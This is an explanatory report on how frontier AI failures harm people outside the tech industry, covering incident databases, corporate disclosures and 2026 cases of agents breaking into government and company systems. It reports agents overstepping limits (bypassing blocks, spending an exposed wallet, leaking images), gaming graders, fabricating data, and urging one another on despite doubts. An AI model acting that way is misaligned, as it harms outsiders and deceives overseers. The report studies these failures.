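# How frontier AI safety failures harm people outside the technology sector

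## What is a frontier AI safety failure, and how can it reach people outside technology?

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent broke into a statistics website that the Australian government runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's research team had set the agent to work on public medical spending, and it found a way around repeated blocks before breaking in. Three months later there was still no evidence that the intrusion had affected any individual, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), but the people who depend on Medicare had no part in building the agent or deciding to run it.

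A frontier AI safety failure is behaviour by a frontier AI system that its developer did not intend and that harms people or could harm them. The Medicare case qualifies because the behaviour could have harmed people. Frontier systems run on the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, uses "frontier" in much the same loose way. Because the models are general-purpose, one model may draft a school essay, a hospital letter and a loan refusal, and a fault in it can turn up in all of them. An agent is an AI system that acts through software by browsing, running code, sending messages or making payments, whereas a plain chatbot only replies.

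Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developer or user wants, not that it lacks the skill to do it. Bengio and colleagues define it broadly, as any tendency to use capabilities in ways that conflict with the intentions, values or norms of developers, users or society at large. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a stricter definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, counting only harm that a system causes "knowingly" and against its developer's intent. If a company deliberately tunes a chatbot to keep lonely people talking, the chatbot may well be misaligned with society under the broad definition, but under the strict one it is working as designed and the complaint is against the company.

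Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high score in training or testing in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of an old boat-racing game in which a program learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Training on human ratings can cause it. Manipulation is influencing someone by deception or by exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving reasons. A chatbot that sets out the costs of a loan and recommends it is using persuasion, which becomes manipulation if the chatbot falsely adds that the offer ends tonight.

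In this report, the provider develops and supplies the AI system, the deployer puts it to use, and the user gives it instructions. A third party is a person who has none of these roles but is affected by the system. One organisation can have several roles. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was provider, deployer and user, while Services Australia, the agency that administers the portal, had none of these roles.

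### Four causes behind the same bad outcome

Suppose a landlord's agent sends a tenant a letter written by a language model, and the letter cites a court ruling that does not exist. At least four things could have gone wrong.

A tenant could receive the same letter citing a false ruling for any of four reasons. The model may have had no reliable record of the rulings in that area and produced something that looked like one, which researchers call a hallucination. It may instead have been misaligned, and supplied a ruling it could have told was doubtful because confident answers had scored well in training. A safeguard may have failed, if the letting agency had bought a product with a citation checker and the checker let the false ruling through. Or the letting agent may have deliberately misused the model by asking for a fake ruling to frighten the tenant.

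Shah and colleagues distinguish similar causes by who, if anyone, meant harm and what the system "knew". In their example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In their example of misalignment, a system gives confident answers that it knows are wrong but that are good enough to pass human checking. Bengio and colleagues use broader categories, grouping unreliability and loss of control under "malfunctions" and keeping malicious use separate. This suits a survey of risks but does not distinguish between the tenant's first two possibilities.

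A workable test puts three questions in order.

1. Did somebody ask for the harm? If so, it is misuse. The culprit need not be the user, since an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that an agent will later read, a trick known as prompt injection.
2. If nobody asked for it, could the model have done better? Give it the same task many times over, without whatever may have pulled it off course, such as a user who plainly hoped for a yes. A model that still gets it wrong lacks the skill. A model that gets it right once the pull has gone looks misaligned.
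3. Whatever the answers so far, what should have stopped the harm? A filter, a permission setting or a human check may have failed, or may never have been there.

The third question applies in every case because whenever a safeguard fails to catch a harm, something else started that harm.

The second question is harder to answer. Shah and colleagues admit that they use "know" very broadly, to cover an "instinctive" bias left by training and even cases where training has taught a model to believe that a harmful action is good. Replays can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour on the second run is weak evidence about the first. Records made at the time are better evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep such records, particularly of an agent's tool use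 and its reasoning trace (the text a model writes as it works through a task), and give them to investigators on request. The tool log shows what the agent did, and the trace can help to show why, though it isn't conclusive.

The test gives a mixed answer in the Medicare case. The agent was asked to research spending, not to break in. It did not lack skill, since OpenAI's notification to Services Australia stated that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. That points towards misalignment, because the agent kept pursuing the data well beyond what its task permitted. A reasoning trace might show whether it treated the blocks as a refusal or as a technical fault to work around. But there was also a gap in the safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament,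 describes an internal agent without the usual protections of OpenAI's public models. Services Australia later confirmed that the portal also had a security hole.

Shah and colleagues say that their categories overlap and that many real cases will combine them. Sexualised fake images are an example. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes how people have summoned the chatbot Grok beneath someone's social media post and had it digitally undress the person in the picture. That is misuse, and it works because image systems refuse too few requests. It is not obviously misalignment with the user, who got what he asked for. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that, for much more powerful future systems, many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that faithfully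 serves its user will also serve a malicious one. It also argues that this trade-off between alignment and preventing misuse is not inevitable in principle.

Distinguishing the causes is useful because their remedies differ. Shah and colleagues list greater capability as one remedy for mistakes, but it would not have helped Services Australia, where a less capable agent would probably have given up the first time it was blocked.

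### Four channels to the people affected

Knowing what caused a failure is not enough to identify who was harmed. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory based *Agent DoG* (2026), a system for diagnosing unsafe behaviour by agents, on this distinction. *Agent DoG* criticises earlier lists for putting prompt injection and unauthorised access in the same category, although the first is a source of risk and the second is an action by the agent. It therefore classifies the source of a risk, the way the agent fails and the resulting harm independently of one another. The same reasoning applies to the routes by which harm reaches people, since a misaligned model and a merely incompetent one can harm the same person by the same route.

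**A person talks to the system.** A 61-year-old man asks a chatbot whether he should move his workplace pension into a single fund that a friend recommended, and his wording shows which answer he wants. The model is sycophantic and agrees with him, so he moves the money, and the fund collapses. He is a user who chose to consult the AI, but the loss also falls on a third party, his wife, who was counting on the same pension and never used the chatbot.

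The couple are invented, but many readers will know how persuasive such an answer can be. Ghosh and colleagues contrast a search engine, which typically returns a range of sources, with a chatbot, which usually gives one confident reply and rarely signals that it could be disputed. References can make matters worse, since they suggest that somebody has already checked the answer. This critique draws on other people's research rather than an experiment, and it does not measure how often people act on bad answers. It does explain why the man's decision to use the chatbot was only a weak form of consent. He chose to ask a question, but he had no say in the model's bias and probably didn't know it had one.

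**A professional or institution relies on the system when dealing with that person.** In another hypothetical example, a housing officer with forty files to clear asks a model to summarise a tenant's record. The summary includes a missed rent payment that appears nowhere in the file, and the officer signs the notice without checking. The tenant may lose her home because of an error by an AI system that the housing office chose. The error led to the notice only because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should have checked it. Unlike the man in the pension case, who could have asked a second question or gone to an adviser, the tenant may not know that an AI system had any part in the decision, so she has no reason to ask for the summary or dispute it.

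**An agent acts on outsiders' property or data.** In the Medicare case, nobody on the Australian side relied on the agent's output or knew it was running. OpenAI's researchers chose to run it, and a public agency had to investigate and repair its systems at taxpayers' expense. OpenAI said the agent read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, but that the company found no evidence it had reached patient-level records. In September, while investigations were still under way, the Prime Minister said more cautiously that no personal information was "believed" to have been accessed.

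Outsiders in this position also depend on the company to tell them what happened. OpenAI first notified Services Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Fortune (2026) reported another case, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year and the company confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story.

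**A failure in a shared system can harm everyone who relies on it.** In an example from Shah and colleagues, a utility uses an AI agent on its power grid, and a power line burns out. The utility chose the AI, but every household the line served loses power, including those that have never used a chatbot. The example is an illustration, and their paper reports no such blackout.

In a small but real case from May 2023, verified Twitter accounts shared an AI-generated image of smoke from a Pentagon explosion that never happened, and Ghosh and colleagues note that the stock market briefly dipped. Anyone who sold during the dip could have lost money as a result, whether or not they had seen the image. The cause was human deception using an AI model as a tool, so harm can reach people through this channel without a misaligned system.

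The AI service can itself be the shared system. In July 2026, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex went down for users in countries including the United States, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), from the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), did not class the outage itself as harm. That seems right for the outage alone, because an outage hurts people only when something they need depends on the service. The loss then falls on the customers of businesses that had no fallback.

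Having several suppliers may give less protection than it appears to. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which models of different sizes and families were asked for a metaphor about time, and all gave one of the same two answers. That similarity is harmless in a metaphor, but if models were as alike in judging borrowers or reading market news, they would produce correlated errors, which are mistakes that many systems or users make together because they rely on the same or similar models. The experiment does not establish that models are this alike in those tasks.

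### How many people are exposed

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to figures from an OpenAI press briefing. Bloomberg covered the briefing, and the Chinese outlet DoNews relayed the figures in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The company had reported 900 million in February and, as CTV News reported, passed one billion active users in July. The December total would be about one in seven people worldwide if every user were a separate person. That is doubtful, because OpenAI acknowledged in a study cited by Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

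AI use also varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues estimate that in early 2026 more than half the population used it in some countries, but probably less than a tenth did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

These numbers cover the first channel, people who talk to the system themselves. We have only rough proxies for the second. OpenAI reported more than nine million paying business users in February, and said in July that its models reached more than two million businesses. We can't tell from either figure how many patients, tenants or borrowers each account affects, and one housing officer may handle hundreds of files. A count of users is the wrong measure for the remaining two channels. Services Australia did not have to be an OpenAI customer for the agent to reach its server, and a household in a country where hardly anyone uses a chatbot can still hold savings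 in a market that reacts to a fake photograph.

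## How many people outside the industry have been harmed so far?

Nobody knows, because the public records count incidents, not how many people each one harmed. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) pools three public databases and has the same gaps they do. It lists 9,001 incidents since January 2016 in which an AI system contributed to harm or allegedly did. One is an accident in an Amazon warehouse, where an automated machine punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. It counts the same as an incident in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a single student to die.

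### How a news story becomes an incident

Editors review each entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is automated and groups news articles that seem to describe the same event.

The three databases also differ in what they count as an incident. The AIID includes alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment. The OECD requires that an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and it lists events that could plausibly have led to harm separately as hazards. AIAAIC includes "sudden" events that become public and amount to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The Medicare break-in, which as far as anyone knows affected no individual, would count as a near harm in the AIID but might be only a hazard under the OECD's definition.

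*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters a harm must pass to enter an incident database. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise that AI played a part, and a record has to survive. That record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. The Medicare case was held up at the fourth filter for twelve weeks. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in English passes all six easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a hypothetical credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

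Slow harms are also hard to count. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. Every record in the study came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none contained a child's own account.

The entries that are recorded vary enormously in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Twelve AIID entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, nearly all of them from two entries about whole platforms. The OECD monitor, by contrast, overcounted. Only three individual cases remained of its 77 matching entries for the same year after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

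### Who the harm falls on

Before counting, Allmendinger and colleagues dropped OECD reports in which no harm had occurred, merged duplicates, and treated a later lawsuit or investigation as part of the original incident. Of the 9,001 incidents that remained, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the OECD monitor.

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then labelled each incident with one of 24 risk types, the party harmed, the point at which the harm arose, and the organisations that provided or deployed the system. A smaller model relabelled a tenth of the incidents, and a person checked 100. The person's judgments closely matched the main model's labels (a score of 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The two models' labels for who had been harmed matched somewhat less closely, at 0.76 to 0.83. The models' instructions counted a harm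 alleged in a lawsuit as a reported harm, so inclusion in the collection does not mean the harm took place.

Malicious use makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents, and failures of AI system safety make up 13%. Misalignment itself is hard to identify because each incident is assigned only one of 24 risk types. One type covers systems that act against their operators' or users' intent, but a case of harmful flattery could easily be classified as "overreliance and unsafe use" instead. No label records whether the model could have done better.

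*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues) covers 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers classified each incident by whether the people harmed had chosen to interact with the system. Most incidents harmed people who had not, such as a woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake or the staff of a magazine that received large numbers of AI-written stories. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents and hallucination to 56. Hallucination was the most frequent cause of harm to people who used the system themselves, while other people were harmed mainly by users' deliberate acts, either malicious use or passing off AI work where people expected a human's.

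This is good evidence that outsiders appear often in the record, but it has two weaknesses. The coders assumed the worst case when a report did not state whether harm had occurred. They also treated "society" as a harmed outsider, so a faked speech by a politician counts even if no identifiable person lost anything.

An earlier analysis of 639 incidents by Velázquez and colleagues found the opposite, that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the older kinds of AI in that sample. They may be right, but the earlier study also differed in method, because it used language models to classify the incidents. Expert opinion does not settle the question either, because the 272 specialists surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated users and the affected public together as the most vulnerable.

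### What companies tell their investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would think important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. A harm to an outsider belongs in these filings only if it threatens the company's finances. To find out how often that happens, Allmendinger and colleagues compared the incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies.

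The researchers excluded most incidents (6,771) at this stage because no SEC-registered company had provided or deployed the system. This removed incidents that involved only private firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the 2,230 that remained, 1,901 had usable filings from both before and after the event. For each of these, the researchers checked whether the company had named that type of risk beforehand, and whether it named the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself.

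In 950 cases, half the total, the company did neither. In 845 the risk type appeared both before and after, in 99 only afterwards, and in 7 only before. The results differed sharply by type of harm:

| Kind of harm | Matched incidents | Risk type disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| System failures: attacks on the AI system, false information, unreliable performance | 796 | 67% |
| Social system harms: disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, concentration of power | 169 | 2% |

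For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned in its filings that AI might produce "harmful content", which covers Gemini's message to the student. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet did not name that type of risk in any filing before or after. Companies also disclosed risks less often when the harm was broader. They never disclosed the risk type in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups, and 78% of those that harmed society at large.

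The 2% disclosure rate for social system harms depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they repeated the match with seven broad categories instead of 24, the rate rose to 42%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers now counted as a warning about the whole information ecosystem. The rate for system failures stayed at 67%. The gap is therefore real, but its size is less certain. The 67% is also generous, since a sentence as vague as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed" can count as disclosure. A company that didn't disclose a harm didn't necessarily break the law, because it may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the harm would cost it very little.

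Disclosure has improved since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of incidents whose risk type was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although it barely changed for social system harms. However, companies do not seem to be learning from their own accidents. Only 6% of companies' first disclosures of a risk type came within a year after an incident of that type involving the same company.

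Companies can also name a type of risk much more easily than they can admit to a specific incident. In SEC filings, they reported the incident itself in 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%. That count excludes blog posts and private notices to regulators, and few laws require further disclosure.

### Why a count is not a rate

To say how risky AI is, one would have to divide the harm by the amount of use. Suppose a chatbot becomes safer and more popular over two years, while newspapers grow more interested in it. These figures are invented:

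| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million |
| Harmful replies | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful replies per million conversations | 10 | 5 |
| Share of harmful replies that the press reports | 2% | 10% |
| Database entries | 2 | 20 |

Anyone watching the database would see a tenfold rise. In fact the harm has doubled and the risk per conversation has halved.

Mengesha and colleagues found something similar in real data. They estimate that Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from 60% of the total to about a third. The researchers extended OpenAI's figures for its own models to every other chatbot, and they calculate only a 59% chance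 that use rose while risk per use fell. Their estimate counts bad replies and doesn't measure how many people were hurt.

Usage data of even this quality is rare. Self-driving cars are an exception, because companies testing them in California must report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the state's collision reports with the AIID's press-based entries from 2019 to early 2025. The state recorded between 1 and 22 collisions each month, while the AIID never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in over half the months. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Car crashes leave wreckage and police reports, so press coverage of bad chatbot advice may well be even less complete.

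The number of incidents depends heavily on what counts as one. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, analysed 6,639 "incidents" connected with language models. Of these, 6,297 were records from software security databases, mostly notices about flaws and patches, and only 342 were AIAAIC reports of harm. Counts also depend on what companies disclose. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, takes its largest group of records from a single research site. Companies with well-developed disclosure programmes appear in the registry more often, so they can look worse than companies that hide their failures.

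Insurers have a commercial reason to work out a proper incident rate, but EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that they lack the reliable incident data to do so. They would also need to know how severe the incidents are, because a rate counts a small loss and a death equally. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025 and 2026. The suits are allegations, and the paper's lead author works for a company that insures AI.

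### How much of the record involves frontier language models?

None of these studies gives a share for the record as a whole. Allmendinger and colleagues' coding rules put chatbots under "deep learning", along with any facial recognition system that a report describes as a neural network, so that label can't be used to tell chatbots from those systems.

The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues' study of 499 generative AI incidents. Systems that produce text accounted for 219 of them, or 44%, and systems with more than one kind of output for another 62. The 219 incidents are equal to about 8% of the 2,872 that the AIID and AIAAIC supplied to the larger collection. That is a crude minimum for text generators' share, because Li and colleagues published in May 2025 and the larger collection runs to September 2026. The share for frontier models could be lower, since some of those text generators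 were probably older or weaker.

Abraham and colleagues found 296 deepfake incidents and 75 involving self-driving vehicles in the AI Incident Database. The database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, so deepfakes made up roughly a quarter of them.

The mix of companies involved seems to be shifting. Between 2016 and 2019, every system failure of a type that a company had disclosed as a risk involved Tesla. From 2024 to 2026, Alphabet accounted for 165 of 307 such failures and Tesla for 56. The comparison with filings left out OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. But OpenAI's total can include fake images and videos that people made with its tools, as well as failures of its language models.

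## What have AI agents done to outsiders without permission?

In 2026, AI agents got into government websites and another company's servers, spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given them, and posted ChatGPT users' private images online. Most of the known cases involve OpenAI, and nearly all happened while a developer or a contractor was training or testing a model. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

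### The Medicare break-in

The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. At around 4am or 5am on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in the United States), it retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. Information Age compiled this timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

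OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but the company did not email Services Australia until 10 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to tell people early, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

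The government was also slow to respond. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until a daily check of the inbox the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Staff began checking OpenAI's claim after the weekend, on Monday 14 September, and confirmed the security hole the next day. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

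Australians therefore learned of the break-in 97 days after it happened. OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days of the delay and the government for the other 14, some of which it spent fixing the security hole. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had good procedures for malicious hacking but none designed for an event like this one. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond one agency's security. The government backed the review's 18 recommendations in November (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident*). One of them is to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents.

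The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, which researchers often use. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or login credentials, deleted anything or kept a way to get back in. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said that it was now public. He compared the site's security to a fence that was not "particularly high", but he complained that the agent had got past that security without anyone asking it to.

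OpenAI's account and the government's differ in two places. Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's public account that day mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. But OpenAI had admitted in an email to Services Australia two weeks earlier that the agent wrote one small test file, so the two sides disagreed less than their public statements suggested. It is still unclear whether the agent wrote any other files.

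Albanese and OpenAI also described the agent's purpose differently. Albanese assumed that OpenAI had commercial reasons for researching spending on particular medicines. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI said the incident happened during internal training and evaluation. The apology covers more than one site, and OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

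### Hospital data, private images and somebody else's wallet

Also in June, an internal OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that the company has not named. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, the site initially blocked the model's request, but the model was "highly persistent" and eventually got the data. Bed figures are unlikely to identify a patient, but OpenAI rated the case critical. The title of its report also includes the term "server secrets", which usually means the passwords and keys protecting a system.

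OpenAI gave the same rating to another case from June, in which a model looking up public data gained access to an organisation's internal systems and changed them. This could be worse for the organisation than a stolen file, because it has to find out what the model changed and whether anything depended on it.

On 26 June a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, the predecessor to GPT-6 Astra, needed to pay for something to complete a test. It used a cryptocurrency wallet that it had found publicly exposed, not one provided by the testers. OpenAI discovered the payment in September. The company's title for the case describes a "funded test" wallet, so this may have been a developer's money for trying out software, not someone's savings. Forlini does not say how much the model spent. The case shows that an agent in a test can spend someone's real money without their knowledge, which is a different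 problem from a consumer's own shopping agent buying the wrong thing.

Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, reports that OpenAI's agents took 53 users' images, which the company had kept in anonymised form to train its models, and posted them to image-hosting sites through unlisted links. By 25 September the hosts had removed most of them. The seriousness of the leak depends largely on whether the images were photographs of real people or pictures that users had generated with AI, which OpenAI did not specify. Although the users had chosen to use ChatGPT, they had nothing to do with the agents that took their images.

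Some other cases combined a search for unauthorised access with dishonesty. In one example from *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), an OpenAI model searched public code for access keys that other people had exposed by mistake, and tried to use disposable email addresses. When it still could not get the company earnings data it was looking for, it made up the figures.

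### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the July breach of Hugging Face the most severe event his company has seen. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents were taking a difficult cybersecurity test, and some of them looked for the answers on outside services.

OpenAI said the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Quartz (2026) reported that they also accessed one account on each of four services, which OpenAI did not name.

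Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know whose agent was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July and told Hugging Face the next day. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

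OpenAI could have stopped its agents sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in OpenAI's research systems. The people who dealt with the outage did not understand why those messages mattered, and the tests resumed within days.

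### What the graders rewarded

None of these agents had instructions to break into anything belonging to an outsider. The leading explanation is that their training had rewarded similar behaviour.

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Suppose the task is to find out how many hospital beds a region had in 2009, but the website that holds the figure blocks access to it. If the grader checks only the number, an agent that gets around the block and returns the right number gets full marks, while one that reports the block gets none. Over many rounds, the model becomes more likely to try to get around access restrictions. This is a form of reward hacking in which the agent bypasses restrictions on someone else's system without permission.

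Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed an explanation for the Hugging Face breach in a September essay that Forlini quotes. When a scoring program fails to detect cheating, he wrote, it still gives the reward, which makes cheating more likely next time. OpenAI's investigation partly supports this explanation. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behaviour. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI concludes only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to the July breach.

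The hospital-bed case offers more direct evidence. The AI model that graded the agent's research did not consistently flag the unauthorised access as a problem. It marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect, so an agent could, at least sometimes, break in and still get credit. Graders have also misbehaved themselves. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation.

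Careless scoring does not fully explain the agents' behavior. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took more risks the longer they worked.

Many agents had already found the correct answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the grader would also check how they had reached the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra days of intrusion did not improve their scores. Adding the check looks like an incomplete remedy, because it could drive a persistent agent to hide its cheating better unless the agent can also report, without being penalized, that a task is impossible.

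Many security experts put more weight on the missing safeguards and think basic security controls could have prevented many of the incidents, Fried and Sabin report. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, accepted part of the criticism and blamed both weak controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. Training and poor security can both contribute, since training can make an agent prone to breaking in and poor security can give it the opportunity. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and says it has improved how it grades them.

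### Doubts about permission

Several agents wrote down objections to what they were doing and then carried on. During the Hugging Face breach, one agent described the attack in its reasoning trace as "arguably unauthorized" and continued: "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." Another agent noted that its task did not extend to Hugging Face's real systems and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could draw one another into behaviour that nobody intended.

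In the hospital-bed case, the model questioned more than once in its trace whether its actions were "ethical". In the cryptocurrency case, the model wrote something closer to an excuse. It questioned whether it had permission to use the wallet, then reasoned that the wallet was public and its "funds could be stolen anytime". Later it described the money as "effectively abandoned".

These passages make a simple mistake an unlikely explanation, because the agent had raised the objection that the wallet belonged to somebody else and then spent the money anyway. However, the traces are imperfect evidence of why an agent acted, and OpenAI chose which lines to publish. A collection of incidents also can't show how often the same doubts led an agent to stop, because an agent that stops usually leaves no incident to record.

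In at least one known case, an agent stopped. Anthropic found the case when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face breach.

### Tests that reached real targets

Anthropic found six runs, across three incidents, in which its Claude models had reached outside systems. That is about one run in 23,500, a rate that applies only to cybersecurity tests. Rob Robinson (2026), who runs the legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery, explains that the instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. The newest model in the review recognised that it had reached a real system and stopped. Others carried on as if they were in a simulation, even when the evidence suggested otherwise.

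Anthropic classed the events as an operational failure rather than a failure of alignment. This fairly describes how they started, since the models were told to attack a target and given wrong information about where they were. The classification is less convincing for the runs in which a model had evidence that the system was real. Anthropic also told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none.

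The security-testing company Irregular ran the test environments in Anthropic's case and in similar cases at OpenAI and Meta, so reliance on one contractor exposed outsiders to models from three competing developers. In the OpenAI case, the invented name of a practice target happened to match a real web address. The model mistook the real website for part of the exercise, broke into it and used login details it found. OpenAI said that Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. A press report that the model had also altered the company's internal systems was still unconfirmed in August.

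In July, AI agents run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took 19 actions that the institute had not approved. The agents used Anthropic and OpenAI models, and the institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. In the most serious episode, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, the person who decides which changes the project accepts. The institute said the attempts failed and that it found no resulting harm.

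Robinson treats this case as a failure of authorisation, not of containment. The institute had given the agents internet access, and they used it for things the institute had not approved. According to the institute, no model broke out of its test environment.

### How serious was the harm?

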